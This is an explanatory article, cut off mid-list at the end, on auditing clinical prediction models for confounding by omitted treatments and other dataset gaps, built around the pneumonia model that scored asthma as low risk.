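# Auditing clinical risk models for missing treatment data and confounded treatment effects

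## The pneumonia model that scored asthma as a sign of low risk

A clinical prediction model, or risk model, is a formula or computer program that uses facts recorded about a patient to estimate the probability of some outcome, such as death within 30 days. These facts, such as age, blood pressure, a history of cancer or a laboratory value, are the model's features. Developers fit the model to training data, the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, and then check it on a test set of patients they held back. Doctors can use the scores to help decide whom to admit to hospital, watch closely or send home.

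Doctors gave some of those past patients drugs, oxygen or a bed in intensive care, and these decisions changed who lived and who died. A dataset's treatment policy is the pattern, written or unwritten, by which doctors treated its patients. When the features leave out the treatments, their effect shows up in the weights of whatever features the treated patients had in common, and the model can score a group of very sick patients as low risk because doctors treated them well. Auditing a risk model for this fault means finding the affected features, working out what information was missing, and judging whether the predictions are safe for the decision at hand. The best-known example comes from a pneumonia project in Pittsburgh in the 1990s.

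### A project to keep low-risk patients out of hospital

The Cost-Effective Health Care project brought together physicians who studied pneumonia outcomes at the University of Pittsburgh and machine-learning researchers from that university and Carnegie Mellon University. It aimed to define a group of patients with community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside hospital) whom doctors could safely treat at home, according to *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995). This was meant to save money, since hospital care for such a patient cost on average 18 to 28 times as much as home care, according to figures cited in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005).

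The investigators worked with two datasets, which retellings of the story tend to run together.

| | MedisGroups data | Pneumonia PORT data |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 14,199, all in hospital | 2,287, some in hospital and some at home |
| Source | 78 US hospitals, 1987–1988 | Five institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, 1991–1994 |
| Outcome to predict | Death in hospital | "Dire outcome": death within 30 days, a severe complication, or intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock |
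| Training and test patients | 9,847 and 4,352 | 1,601 and 686 |
| Frequency of the outcome | About 11% | 11.5% of test patients |

Clinical experts picked 46 features for the MedisGroups patients, including asthma, from the medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray. No feature recorded intensive care, antibiotics or any other treatment given in hospital.

Ambrosino and colleagues used these data to train a rule learner, a program that searches the records for rules of the form "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above a certain level, predict low risk". The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among patients labelled low risk. The researchers therefore made the program treat labelling a patient low risk who then died as many times worse than labelling a patient high risk who survived. When the first mistake counted as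 30 times worse, the rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low risk, and 15 of those died. This met the clinicians' target and identified about a third of the patients as people who might have stayed at home.

### The 1997 comparison of eight methods

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) gives the fullest account of the work on the MedisGroups data. It compares the rule learner with seven other methods, including a neural network and logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes in medicine.

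Logistic regression adds up its features on a scale called log-odds. If the probability of death is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The model has the form

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where each x is a feature and each b is a weight estimated from the training data. A probability of 10% corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2, and 50% corresponds to 0. A feature that adds 1 to the log-odds takes a patient from 10% to about 23%. A feature with a weight of −0.5 takes the same patient down to about 6%. Anyone who can read the list of weights can therefore see which features push the predicted risk up and which push it down.

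A neural network has no such list. The one in the 1997 study passed its inputs through a layer of eight intermediate units and had roughly 600 weights, none of which alone represented a single feature's effect on risk. Cooper and colleagues called this a weakness because it was hard to see what a trained network had learned, or to correct it with medical knowledge that the training data lacked.

The researchers chose a measure that fit the decision the model was meant to support. They took the patients each model rated most likely to survive and counted how many had died. For most of the models, the safest 10% of the test patients, about 435 people, included only one or two deaths. As the selected share rose from 10% to 60%, the error rates of all eight models stayed within one percentage point of each other. The researchers estimated that detecting a difference between logistic regression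 and the other models would require at least 27,000 patients, and more than two million for some comparisons. So on this dataset, for this use, the choice of method hardly affected measured accuracy.

### The rule and the explanation for it

The 1997 paper lists asthma only in tables of variables and does not mention the asthma rule. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) brought the story to a wide audience. Rich Caruana had trained neural networks for the original project as a graduate student.

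Caruana and colleagues reported that the rule learner produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The rule described the records correctly, even though doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, they wrote, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died. A program that used this rule to decide on admission would have rated these patients low risk and suggested sending them home, without the care that had kept their death rate down.

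The logistic regression model had also learned this pattern, as a negative weight on asthma. The model was easy to correct by setting that weight to zero or making it positive.

### Why the investigators set the neural network aside

The neural network was the project's most accurate model. On one of the datasets, Caruana and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. A difference of 0.09 is large, and it seems like a lot to give up for a model that people can read.

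The loss in performance from using a readable model was probably much smaller. The two figures come from the PORT data, and a 2005 report on those data by Cooper and colleagues gives results for several training set sizes. Logistic regression reached 0.83 with 800 or 1,200 training patients and fell to 0.77 only with the full 1,601, a drop that Cooper's group thought might come from how they had selected its variables. The rule learner, which people could also read, scored 0.851 against the network's 0.863, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the MedisGroups data, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02.

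The asthma rule also probably came from the MedisGroups data, although Caruana and colleagues do not say which dataset produced it. Asthma is not among the 22 variables in the final rules for the PORT data, as published in 2005, or the 102 variables in the logistic regression model. But Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again in the MedisGroups data in 2015, using a newer kind of readable model. If so, the large accuracy gap and the dangerous rule come from different sets of patients.

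Whatever the size of the gap, the investigators objected to the network because it might have learned other patterns like the asthma rule, and nobody could look inside it to check. The asthma rule itself could have been repaired. Caruana and colleagues say the team could have retrained the network without asthma patients, dropped asthma from the features, or relabelled every asthma patient in the training data as a death, which would at least have forced the predicted risk up. But the investigators had found the rule only because a different, readable model displayed it. They assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, and it could have learned others that the rule learner had missed. Their example was pregnancy. If doctors treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a model may score pregnancy as protective and recommend sending those women home.

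The pregnancy example was hypothetical, but later evidence supported the general concern. The readable 2015 model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to patients with a history of chest pain, patterns the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early, aggressive care was again the cause, and recommended investigating these model terms before anyone used them.

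### How much of the story the records document

The asthma pattern is well supported. Two kinds of model showed it in the 1990s, and a third showed it twenty years later in data that researchers on the team can still access. The evidence for the decision against using the network is Caruana's account. He was there and co-wrote both the 1997 and 2005 papers, but neither paper reports such a decision. The 2005 paper, which does not discuss asthma, instead presents the network as the best model found, estimates that following its advice could save about $1.5 billion a year in US emergency departments, and calls for experimental studies before use.

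The explanation is the weakest part of the account because treatment was not among the 46 features, so nobody could confirm from the modelling data that asthma patients had gone to intensive care more often, or that this had saved them. It was the doctors' interpretation, and sources word it differently. The 2015 paper states it as fact. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, is more careful. He writes that the doctors thought the pattern was "probably" real, and that patients with asthma were probably admitted at once, "or possibly even" sent to intensive care. He adds that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. The North Carolina Medical Journal's introduction to an interview with him mentions early care-seeking and good care but not intensive care. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable*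 presents the doctors' guess as "hospital policy", which is hard to reconcile with records from 78 hospitals in 23 states.

Every patient in the MedisGroups data was in hospital, so admission alone cannot explain why those with asthma did better than the rest. Something must have differed inside the hospital or before arrival. The retellings leave out the possibility of selection. If doctors admit people with asthma even when their pneumonia is mild, the asthma patients in an inpatient dataset will on average be less ill, whatever treatment they then get.

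Newer studies of other diseases also link asthma to lower mortality, and they suggest that intensive care does not fully explain the link. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers 2,469 people with severe sepsis, all of whom were in intensive care whether or not they had asthma. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, against 34.4% of those without asthma. These are raw rates, and the groups may have differed in age or severity. In *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, the odds of death among hospitalised patients were 27% lower for those with asthma. Neither study is about pneumonia in the 1980s or shows that asthma protects patients.

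### A true pattern and a safe basis for a decision

Ordinary accuracy checks would not have caught the problem. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Another standard check is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about one in ten patients given a 10% risk should have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. The best network in the 2005 study was trained to rank patients, not to produce probabilities, so its high AUROC does not show that it was well calibrated.

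But both checks use test patients from the same hospitals and years as the training patients, treated under the same policy. Among those patients, people with asthma did die less often than their other features would suggest. A model that gives them low risk scores will therefore tend to look better on both checks, and removing the asthma pattern will tend to make it look slightly worse.

Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana gives the example of an insurer that wants to forecast deaths and costs. Its customers will keep receiving the usual care, so the lower risk for asthma is correct and useful. But a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care.

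The Pittsburgh investigators knew that their data did not settle this. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues stated that they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death when treated in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Doctors had good reason to think this false for asthma. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have tested the assumption directly, but the investigators rejected this as unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home. They suggested randomising the doctors instead, giving the decision aid to only some of them, and comparing how their patients fared.

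The PORT data included patients treated at home and in hospital, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. At the cut-off that the 2005 study examined most closely, the network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, and only five of them had a dire outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how those patients would have done at home.

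## How treatment effects enter a model that never sees the treatment

If the Pittsburgh doctors were right about the asthma rule, the models had picked up the effect of a treatment that was not among their features. This can happen in any risk model trained on patients who received treatment, because the treatment has changed the outcomes the model learns from.

### What a model learns when treatment is missing

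Let X stand for a patient's recorded features, Y for the outcome (here, death) and t for the treatment the patient got. A risk model estimates P(Y | X), the probability of death among patients with features X. Some of those patients got one treatment and some got another, so their overall death rate is an average over the treatments:

P(Y | X) = Σₜ P(Y | X, t) · P(t | X)

The sign Σₜ means adding up one term for each possible treatment. In each term, P(Y | X, t) is the death rate among patients with features X who got treatment t, which depends on how ill these patients are and how well the treatment works. P(t | X) is the share of patients with features X who got that treatment, so it describes the treatment policy. A model trained only on X and Y estimates the total and cannot split it into its parts. It can therefore estimate the same risk for a group with mild disease and a group with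 severe disease and excellent treatment.

The formula also shows when the problem is large. Suppose doctors can choose between ordinary care and something better, and the patients who get the better treatment are otherwise like those who do not. Then

risk in the records = risk under ordinary care × (1 − s × r)

where s is the share of patients who got the better treatment and r is the fraction by which it cuts their risk. A treatment that halves the risk and reaches 10% of a group lowers the group's recorded death rate by only 5%. If it reaches 90% of the group, it lowers the rate by 45%. The distortion is therefore worst when a treatment works very well and doctors give it to one kind of patient far more often than to others.

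### Two kinds of risk

The total, P(Y | X), is a patient's risk under current care, meaning the probability of the outcome if doctors keep treating such patients as they did in the training data. A doctor choosing a treatment needs the patient's potential risk, the probability of the outcome if this patient were to get, or not get, a specific treatment. Both terms come from *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025), a critique of using prediction models for treatment decisions. The difference between a patient's potential risks with and without a treatment is the treatment's causal effect. Sometimes one of these two risks is enough to make the decision. If the risk without treatment is very low, the patient may not need treatment, however well it works.

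Potential risk also differs from P(Y | X, t), the death rate among patients with recorded features X who actually got treatment t. The two match only if these patients were comparable to those with the same recorded features who did not get the treatment. Doctors try to give treatments to the patients who need them, so the two groups often aren't comparable.

In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) studied 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis for kidney failure, 749 of whom later received a transplant. For a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, they estimated a 43% risk of dying within ten years under the transplant practice of the time. If nobody received transplants, the estimate was 59% to 62%, depending on the statistical method. The gap was smaller for a 70-year-old, because fewer people of that age got transplants.

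The researchers meant the model as an illustration, and it predicted death from only age and type of dialysis. The 60% also depends on the assumption that they had accounted for everything that affected both who received a transplant and who survived. But 43% and 60% could both be correct for the same patient. The 43% is the patient's risk of death given that they may get a transplant, so it describes their prospects. To decide whether to have a transplant, they also need to know their risk without one, which is the 60%.

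### An invented example

The table below gives invented figures for hospital patients with pneumonia. We assume that admission to intensive care was random among patients with asthma and, separately, among those without it.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate under ordinary care | 30% | 12% |
| Death rate under intensive care | 6% | 4% |
| Share who got intensive care | 95% | 10% |
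| Death rate in the records | 7.2% | 11.2% |

The formula gives the values in the last row, which are 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 30% = 7.2% for patients with asthma and 0.10 × 4% + 0.90 × 12% = 11.2% for the other patients.

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous under both kinds of care, yet patients with asthma die less often overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. A logistic regression model with asthma as its only feature would reproduce the last row exactly. It would learn an odds ratio (the odds of death with asthma divided by the odds without it) of about 0.6, which is a weight of about −0.5 on the log-odds scale. Under ordinary care, the odds ratio is about 3.1 and the weight would be about +1.1.

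If the hospital used this model to pick low-risk patients to send home, patients with asthma would go first. Deaths among them would rise from 72 to 300 per 1,000 if they died at home at the rate for ordinary hospital care, an assumption that is probably optimistic.

The sign of the weight depends on the treatment policy. If only half the patients with asthma had gone to intensive care, 18% of them would have died and the odds ratio would have been about 1.7. Asthma starts to look protective when more than about 78% of these patients get intensive care. Two hospitals with identical patients and equally good treatment could therefore produce models whose weights for asthma have opposite signs.

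### Why features and outcomes cannot reveal the problem

A negative weight on asthma does not prove that treatment caused it. The next table compares the invented example with one in which asthma itself protects patients and doctors treat everyone alike. In both columns, 10% of patients without asthma get intensive care and 11.2% die.

| Patients with asthma | Asthma dangerous, care unequal | Asthma protective, care equal |
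|---|---|---|
| Death rate under ordinary care | 30% | 7.6% |
| Death rate under intensive care | 6% | 3.6% |
| Share who got intensive care | 95% | 10% |
| Death rate in the records | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Deaths per 1,000 if all got ordinary care | 300 | 76 |

A dataset that records only asthma and death would look the same in both cases. A learning program would produce the same model from it, with the same AUROC and perfect calibration on new patients from that hospital. Data from more patients would only make the estimates of 7.2% and 11.2% more precise. But withholding intensive care would cause 228 more deaths per 1,000 patients with asthma in one case and four in the other. To tell the cases apart, an auditor needs information from outside the dataset, such as treatment records, an account of how the hospital treated people with asthma, or medical knowledge about the disease.

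Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, prove the same point for a model that predicts a quantity, such as months of survival. In their example the outcome is

Y = X + E · A + random noise

where X is a patient characteristic, A is the amount of treatment, E is the effect of one unit of treatment, and higher values of Y are better. Suppose the average amount of treatment in the past was 1 and each unit adds 1 to the outcome. Now suppose instead that the average was −1, meaning one unit below some standard dose, and each unit takes 1 away. In both cases the past treatment added 1 to the average outcome, because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1. The best prediction for a patient with X = x is x + 1 either way, and it is perfectly calibrated. But another unit of treatment would help the patient in one case and harm the patient in the other.

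Nyberg and colleagues then consider a doctor who knows the formula and correctly expects the treatment to help, but wrongly believes that the average past treatment amount was −1. For a patient with X = 1, the model predicts 2. Given that belief, the doctor can explain this prediction only by concluding that the treatment is harmful. So the doctor withholds it, and the patient's expected outcome falls from 2 to 1. A doctor who knew the true average would have drawn the right conclusion from the same prediction. The example shows that neither good calibration nor careful reasoning is enough to prevent this mistake, but it assumes a perfectly logical doctor and a very simple world, so it does not show how often real doctors make it.

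### Adding the treatment to the features

If the records do include treatment, developers can give it to the model as another feature, which lets the user enter "yes" or "no" and compare the two predictions. In 2025, van Geloven and colleagues examined this and two other common ways of handling treatment, and used published models to show how each can mislead.

One example is PREDICT, a model of the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease developed from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. One of its features is whether a person takes drugs to lower blood pressure. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes these drugs and has a systolic blood pressure of 120, the model predicts a risk of 15%. Changing only the drug entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 11%.

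This is not a reason for her to stop taking her drugs. People on blood pressure drugs usually have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk. The model has no feature for that earlier diagnosis, so the drug entry partly stands in for it. The 11% describes people with similar entries who did not need the drugs, and it does not show what would happen to this woman without them.

To measure the size of the error, Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024, *Making predictions under interventions*) refitted PREDICT to 453,451 people. For those with untreated high blood pressure, changing the drug entry to "yes" raised predicted risk by 41% on average. The published evidence they used for comparison suggests that the drugs reduce risk by about 27%. When they also lowered the blood pressure entry to 130, as if the drugs had worked, predicted risk still rose by 12% on average.

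The researchers also tried a causal method that weights patients to make the treated and untreated groups more alike. Its estimate was 1.16, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 1.62. They considered this increase in risk implausible and concluded that the weighting had almost certainly failed to remove all the differences between the groups. So even a method designed for this problem can fail if the records lack some of the reasons for treatment.

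Changing an entry sometimes shifts the predicted risk by an amount closer to the true effect. When Lin and colleagues changed current smokers to ex-smokers, the predicted risk fell to 0.63 of its earlier value, compared with 0.73 in the published evidence. But the model's output doesn't show whether changing an entry has shifted the risk reasonably, as with smoking, or in the wrong direction, as with blood pressure drugs.

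There is some evidence that people interpret risk models causally. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, report anecdotes of users entering a lower body mass index into QRISK, a British cardiovascular risk calculator, to see what losing weight would do, and suspect the practice is widespread. Researchers make similar mistakes in print. *Prediction or causality?*, a review of observational research, found that 14 of 47 prediction studies interpreted the features they had identified causally, and that these studies often recommended changing the modifiable ones to improve patients' outcomes.

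### Training only on treated or untreated patients

Developers can instead estimate the risk without a treatment by training the model only on patients who did not get it. This would work if those patients were like the patients now being considered for it, but doctors usually had reasons for leaving them untreated.

Suppose that, in the invented example, the 5% of asthma patients who stayed in ordinary care were the mildest cases, and 8% of them died. A model trained only on patients in ordinary care would predict an 8% risk of death for patients with asthma and 12% for patients without it. It would reproduce the asthma rule even though nobody in its training data received intensive care, and its estimate would not apply to the other 95% of patients with asthma.

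Van Geloven and colleagues point out that the model would likewise still give the woman in the PREDICT example a risk of around 11% if the developers had trained it only on people not taking blood pressure drugs. Such restrictions remain common in cardiovascular medicine. *Benefits and harms of antihypertensive treatment*, a recent study of 5.5 million British patient records, notes that existing risk models often exclude people who take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol.

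Excluding people who start treatment later can also make the risk without treatment look too high. Someone who starts a drug in the third year must have survived until then, so excluding them removes a known survivor from the untreated group. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias.

Models trained only on treated patients have the opposite gap. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body when a patient's heart or lungs are failing. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 observational studies that developed models for outcomes after ECMO. All 58 used data only from patients who received ECMO, but 11 had the stated main aim of helping doctors decide whether to start it in new patients. Those models had no data on patients whom doctors had considered for ECMO and turned down.

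EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, has the same limitation. Its developers used data only from patients who had undergone surgery, but suggested that the score could help doctors decide whether to operate. If surgeons had turned away people who seemed too frail, and the records did not capture that frailty, the score would probably underestimate the risk of death for such people.

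### Leaving the treatment out

The remaining option is to ignore treatment, as the Pittsburgh models did, and estimate risk under current care. British doctors use QRISK3, which estimates the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, to help decide whether to offer statins. Its developers excluded people already taking statins but ignored whether the others started later. Sperrin and colleagues use the term "treatment drop-in" for starting a treatment after the prediction but before the outcome. QRISK3's predictions therefore include the benefit of the statins that some of these people went on to take, and a doctor who reads them as the risk without statins will tend to underestimate that risk.

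British doctors commonly offer a statin when a patient's ten-year risk reaches 10%. A hypothetical group of patients would have a risk of 10.5% without statins. If 30% of them start taking statins soon after the prediction, and the drugs reduce risk by a quarter, the group's recorded risk is 10.5% × (1 − 0.3 × 0.25), or about 9.7%. A new patient with the same features would then have a predicted risk just below the threshold because some of the earlier patients took statins. The error is far smaller than in the asthma example because statins have a weaker effect and fewer people in the group take them.

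Risk under current care also depends on where patients are treated. Sperrin and colleagues describe a model from a region where people with severe heart failure often receive a heart transplant. That model would underestimate the risk of death in a region with few donor hearts.

Developers often do not say which approach they took. Van Geloven and colleagues (2020) discuss a review of 16 models that predict death among dialysis patients. For five models, developers stopped following patients when they received a transplant; for three, they counted deaths after transplants; and for another three, they excluded patients who later received one. The developers of the other five did not report how they handled transplants, so readers cannot tell what those models' risk figures mean. This is one reason van Geloven and colleagues call for developers to state a prediction estimand, which specifies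 what a model predicts, for whom, from when and under which treatment conditions.

### Confounding, selection and mediation

Three causal structures produce misleading weights in these models. Epidemiologists draw them as diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An auditor needs to know which structure is present, because the remedy for one can make another worse.

Confounding occurs when something affects both the treatment and the outcome. In the PREDICT example, the arrows are:

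blood pressure drugs ← earlier high blood pressure → cardiovascular disease

The drugs and the disease are correlated partly because they share a cause. When that cause is the reason for giving the treatment, this is called confounding by indication. Adding earlier high blood pressure to the model would help here, if the records contain it.

Selection causes trouble when the way patients enter a dataset links two things that are otherwise unrelated. Several models of patients with heart disease have found that obese patients are less likely to die than others, a pattern known as the obesity paradox. Van Geloven and colleagues offer this possible explanation:

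obesity → heart disease ← other risk factors → death

If heart disease had only two causes, obesity and a dangerous inherited condition, every heart patient who was not obese would have the inherited condition, while many of the obese patients would not. The obese patients would live longer on average, even though obesity had helped none of them. Adding features to the model may not remove this bias, because it comes from who is in the dataset, and the other risk factors may be unmeasured.

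The same structure could contribute to the asthma pattern, if doctors admit people with asthma even when their pneumonia is mild:

asthma → admission to hospital ← severe pneumonia → death

To detect this kind of selection, an auditor would need data on patients whom doctors had sent home, since treatment records from inside the hospital would not show it.

Mediation means that one thing affects another through something in between. If a model includes the intermediate step as a feature, part of the effect disappears from the weight on the original cause. Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *OpenSAFELY*, studied 17 million adults in England, 10,926 of whom died with COVID-19. They reported hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which people in two groups die over time. With adjustment for age and sex only, current smokers had a hazard ratio of 1.14 compared with people who had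 never smoked, a rate 14% higher. Adding chronic respiratory disease to the model lowered the ratio to 0.98, and the full model gave 0.89, as if smoking were protective. One path from smoking to death is:

smoking → respiratory disease → death from COVID-19

When a model already includes respiratory disease, its estimate for smoking leaves out the deaths that smoking causes through that disease. Williamson and colleagues warned against interpreting the figure causally, and found a ratio of 1.07 when they adjusted only for demographic factors. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers nevertheless took the original result as a sign that smoking was protective, and France nearly excluded smokers from its policy of shielding vulnerable people from infection.

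Mediation cannot fully explain such findings. In *Factors Associated With COVID-19 Death in the United States*, current smoking had a hazard ratio of 0.64 after adjustment for age and sex alone. The full model, which added diseases, lowered it only to 0.57. Something else, such as selection or poor recording of smoking, must account for most of the apparent protection in that study.

The doctors' explanation of the asthma rule also involves a mediator, but one that the model leaves out:

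asthma → intensive care → survival

Because the features leave out intensive care, the weight on asthma includes the benefit of that treatment as well as the harm from the disease. The model in the smoking example, by contrast, included the mediator, which hid some of the harm. Whether to include a mediator depends on the question. To find out how dangerous asthma is for someone who stays at home, an analyst has to separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the care it prompts.

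### When risk under current care is useful

Models that ignore treatment have a reasonable defence, because a patient whose risk is high despite the care that such patients usually get seems to need more attention. Lin and colleagues describe the usual argument for basing treatment on risk, which is that the benefits of treatment tend to be larger for people at higher risk, while its harms and costs stay the same or rise more slowly.

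The argument works well when a new treatment is added to existing care. Suppose a new drug reduces the risk of death by a fifth for every patient in the invented example, while their other care stays the same. It would prevent about 22 deaths per 1,000 patients without asthma and 14 per 1,000 with it. Ranking patients by their risk under current care therefore correctly puts those without asthma first.

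The model ranks patients in the wrong order when the decision concerns a treatment that is already part of current care. Intensive care prevents 240 deaths per 1,000 patients with asthma and 80 per 1,000 patients without asthma. A hospital that used the same model to allocate intensive care beds would again put the patients without asthma first, although they benefit only a third as much.

A high predicted risk also does not show that more treatment would help. Nyberg and colleagues give the example of a cancer patient who is predicted to live for only two months. If the patients in the model's training data received very little treatment, intensive treatment might extend this patient's life. If they received the strongest treatment available, it might be better to concentrate on comfort. A doctor who does not know how those patients were treated cannot tell from the prediction which choice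 is better. Van Geloven and colleagues add that "current care" is often so poorly defined that it is hard to say what more aggressive treatment would mean.

Predicting risk under current care is enough when the decision will not change the treatments that affect the outcome. Sperrin and colleagues give the example of palliative care, where patients and their families may want to know what to expect. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024), a preprint of the 2025 critique, suggests using models that predict this risk for psychological support and care planning. For decisions that change treatment, researchers have developed methods to estimate potential risk. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applies some of them to the records of 4 million British patients.

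Monitoring is a less clear case. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a review of models for conditions in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord, accepts that risk under observed care can help doctors decide whom to monitor. But monitoring often leads to earlier treatment, so it can be part of the care that kept a group's risk low. Doctors can add checks for patients with high scores without changing anyone else's care, but taking checks away from patients with low scores could remove what made those scores low.

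## What medical records leave out and how to find the gaps

Missing treatments were only one fault in the Pittsburgh data. A dataset gap is any information that is needed for a decision but missing from the training data, such as a treatment, a measurement, a date or a whole group of patients. Hospital staff keep records to care for patients and to bill for that care, so what a record contains depends on what staff did and why.

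| Kind of gap | Example | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments absent, or entries without dates | No pneumonia feature for intensive care | Timeline of fields, list of treatments |
| Unmeasured values stored as normal | Heart rate of 0 for 91% of pneumonia patients | Histogram of each feature |
| Tests ordered only for patients who look ill | Blood oxygen test missing for 60% of intensive care patients | Missing values by outcome |
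| Patients who never enter the data | No pneumonia patients treated at home | Comparison with the patients facing the decision |
| Features missing at the new site | 7 of 24 features absent in a kidney disease test | Missing values by site |

### Treatments and findings without dates

Ambrosino and colleagues noted that an emergency department doctor deciding on admission would typically have values for all the chosen features. But the recorded values could have been measured later, because the MedisGroups data hold the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, as Cooper and colleagues explained in 1997. A patient who arrived with normal blood pressure and went into shock the next morning therefore appears in the data with dangerously low blood pressure.

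A model can use a low blood pressure reading taken after the admission decision to predict death, but the doctor making that decision does not have the reading yet. The reading may also depend on treatment, since good early care could have kept another patient's blood pressure from falling. Accuracy on the test set was therefore probably higher than it would have been in the emergency department, by an unknown amount. The later PORT data better matched what doctors know when they decide on admission, because Cooper and colleagues used the first available vital signs and laboratory results.

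Diagnosis codes cause a more extreme version of this problem. Hospitals finalise them after discharge, so they can describe events long after the prediction. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital from these codes alone, using MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients from a Boston hospital. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, and the codes with the largest weights included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

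According to the MIMIC documentation, diagnosis codes are assigned after discharge, but Ramadan and colleagues found that 37 of 92 published studies had used them to predict outcomes of the same hospital stay. Some codes, such as those for diabetes, usually describe conditions that doctors already knew about. But the database keeps only the final list of codes, so a developer cannot tell which conditions were known early in the stay and which were found later.

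When a dataset does record treatments, researchers can check whether treatment might explain a strange pattern. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) found that pneumonia patients in the MedisGroups data had a lower risk of death if their creatinine was above 5 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, so the risk should have been higher. Risk also dropped at very high creatinine levels in the MIMIC-IV data, which include treatments. Those data showed that doctors used continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, more often in the same range. This makes dialysis a more credible explanation for the drop, though it doesn't prove that dialysis caused it.

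### Unmeasured values stored as normal

According to a footnote in the 1997 paper by Cooper and colleagues, the MedisGroups database stores a zero both when a value was in the normal range and when the medical record did not mention it. Nobody can tell from the data which a particular zero means.

Heart rate shows the effect most clearly. Caruana and colleagues found that it was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients and never as a value between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly all healthy adults. The discovery surprised them, and they made it only because the model's curve for heart rate looked odd.

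*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) shows how this affects predictions. The paper uses an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a model that adds up one learned curve per feature, each fitted with many small decision trees. Each curve shows how much a feature's value adds to or subtracts from the predicted log-odds of death. A heart rate of 0 contributed −0.04, while the range from 38 to 125, where the model had no data, contributed +0.22. The model filled in the empty range using the high risks on either side of it.

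This does no harm as long as the hospital keeps storing normal heart rates as 0. But if a new hospital enters the true value, say 80, the log-odds rise by 0.26, and a patient's predicted risk goes from 10% to 12.6% only because a healthy heart rate was recorded. Chen and colleagues expected most other kinds of model to have the same problem. They added that previous users of the data had not noticed it, although the 1997 footnote describes the coding.

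Blood urea nitrogen, another measure of kidney function, is also 0 for most patients, and the 2015 model treated 0 as a sign of low risk. Caruana and colleagues suggested that doctors had not ordered the test for patients who looked healthy. That is plausible, but the zeros also include patients who had the test and got a normal result, and either group could account for the low risk.

For medical history, the database stores zero both when asthma is recorded as absent and when the record doesn't mention it. Some patients with asthma may therefore be in the comparison group, and their number cannot be determined from the data.

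### Why a missing test carries information

Missingness is informative when the absence of a value is related to the patient's health or outcome. Statisticians usually distinguish three types of missing data, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, give a clinical example of each:

- **Missing completely at random.** A laboratory technician forgets to record a result, for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient.
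- **Missing at random.** The chance that a value is missing depends only on information in the record. For instance, staff may skip measuring height more often for patients of a certain weight and sex, and the record contains both.
- **Missing not at random.** The chance depends on something the record lacks, often the missing value itself. A doctor may not measure a patient's lactate, for example, because the doctor expects it to be normal.

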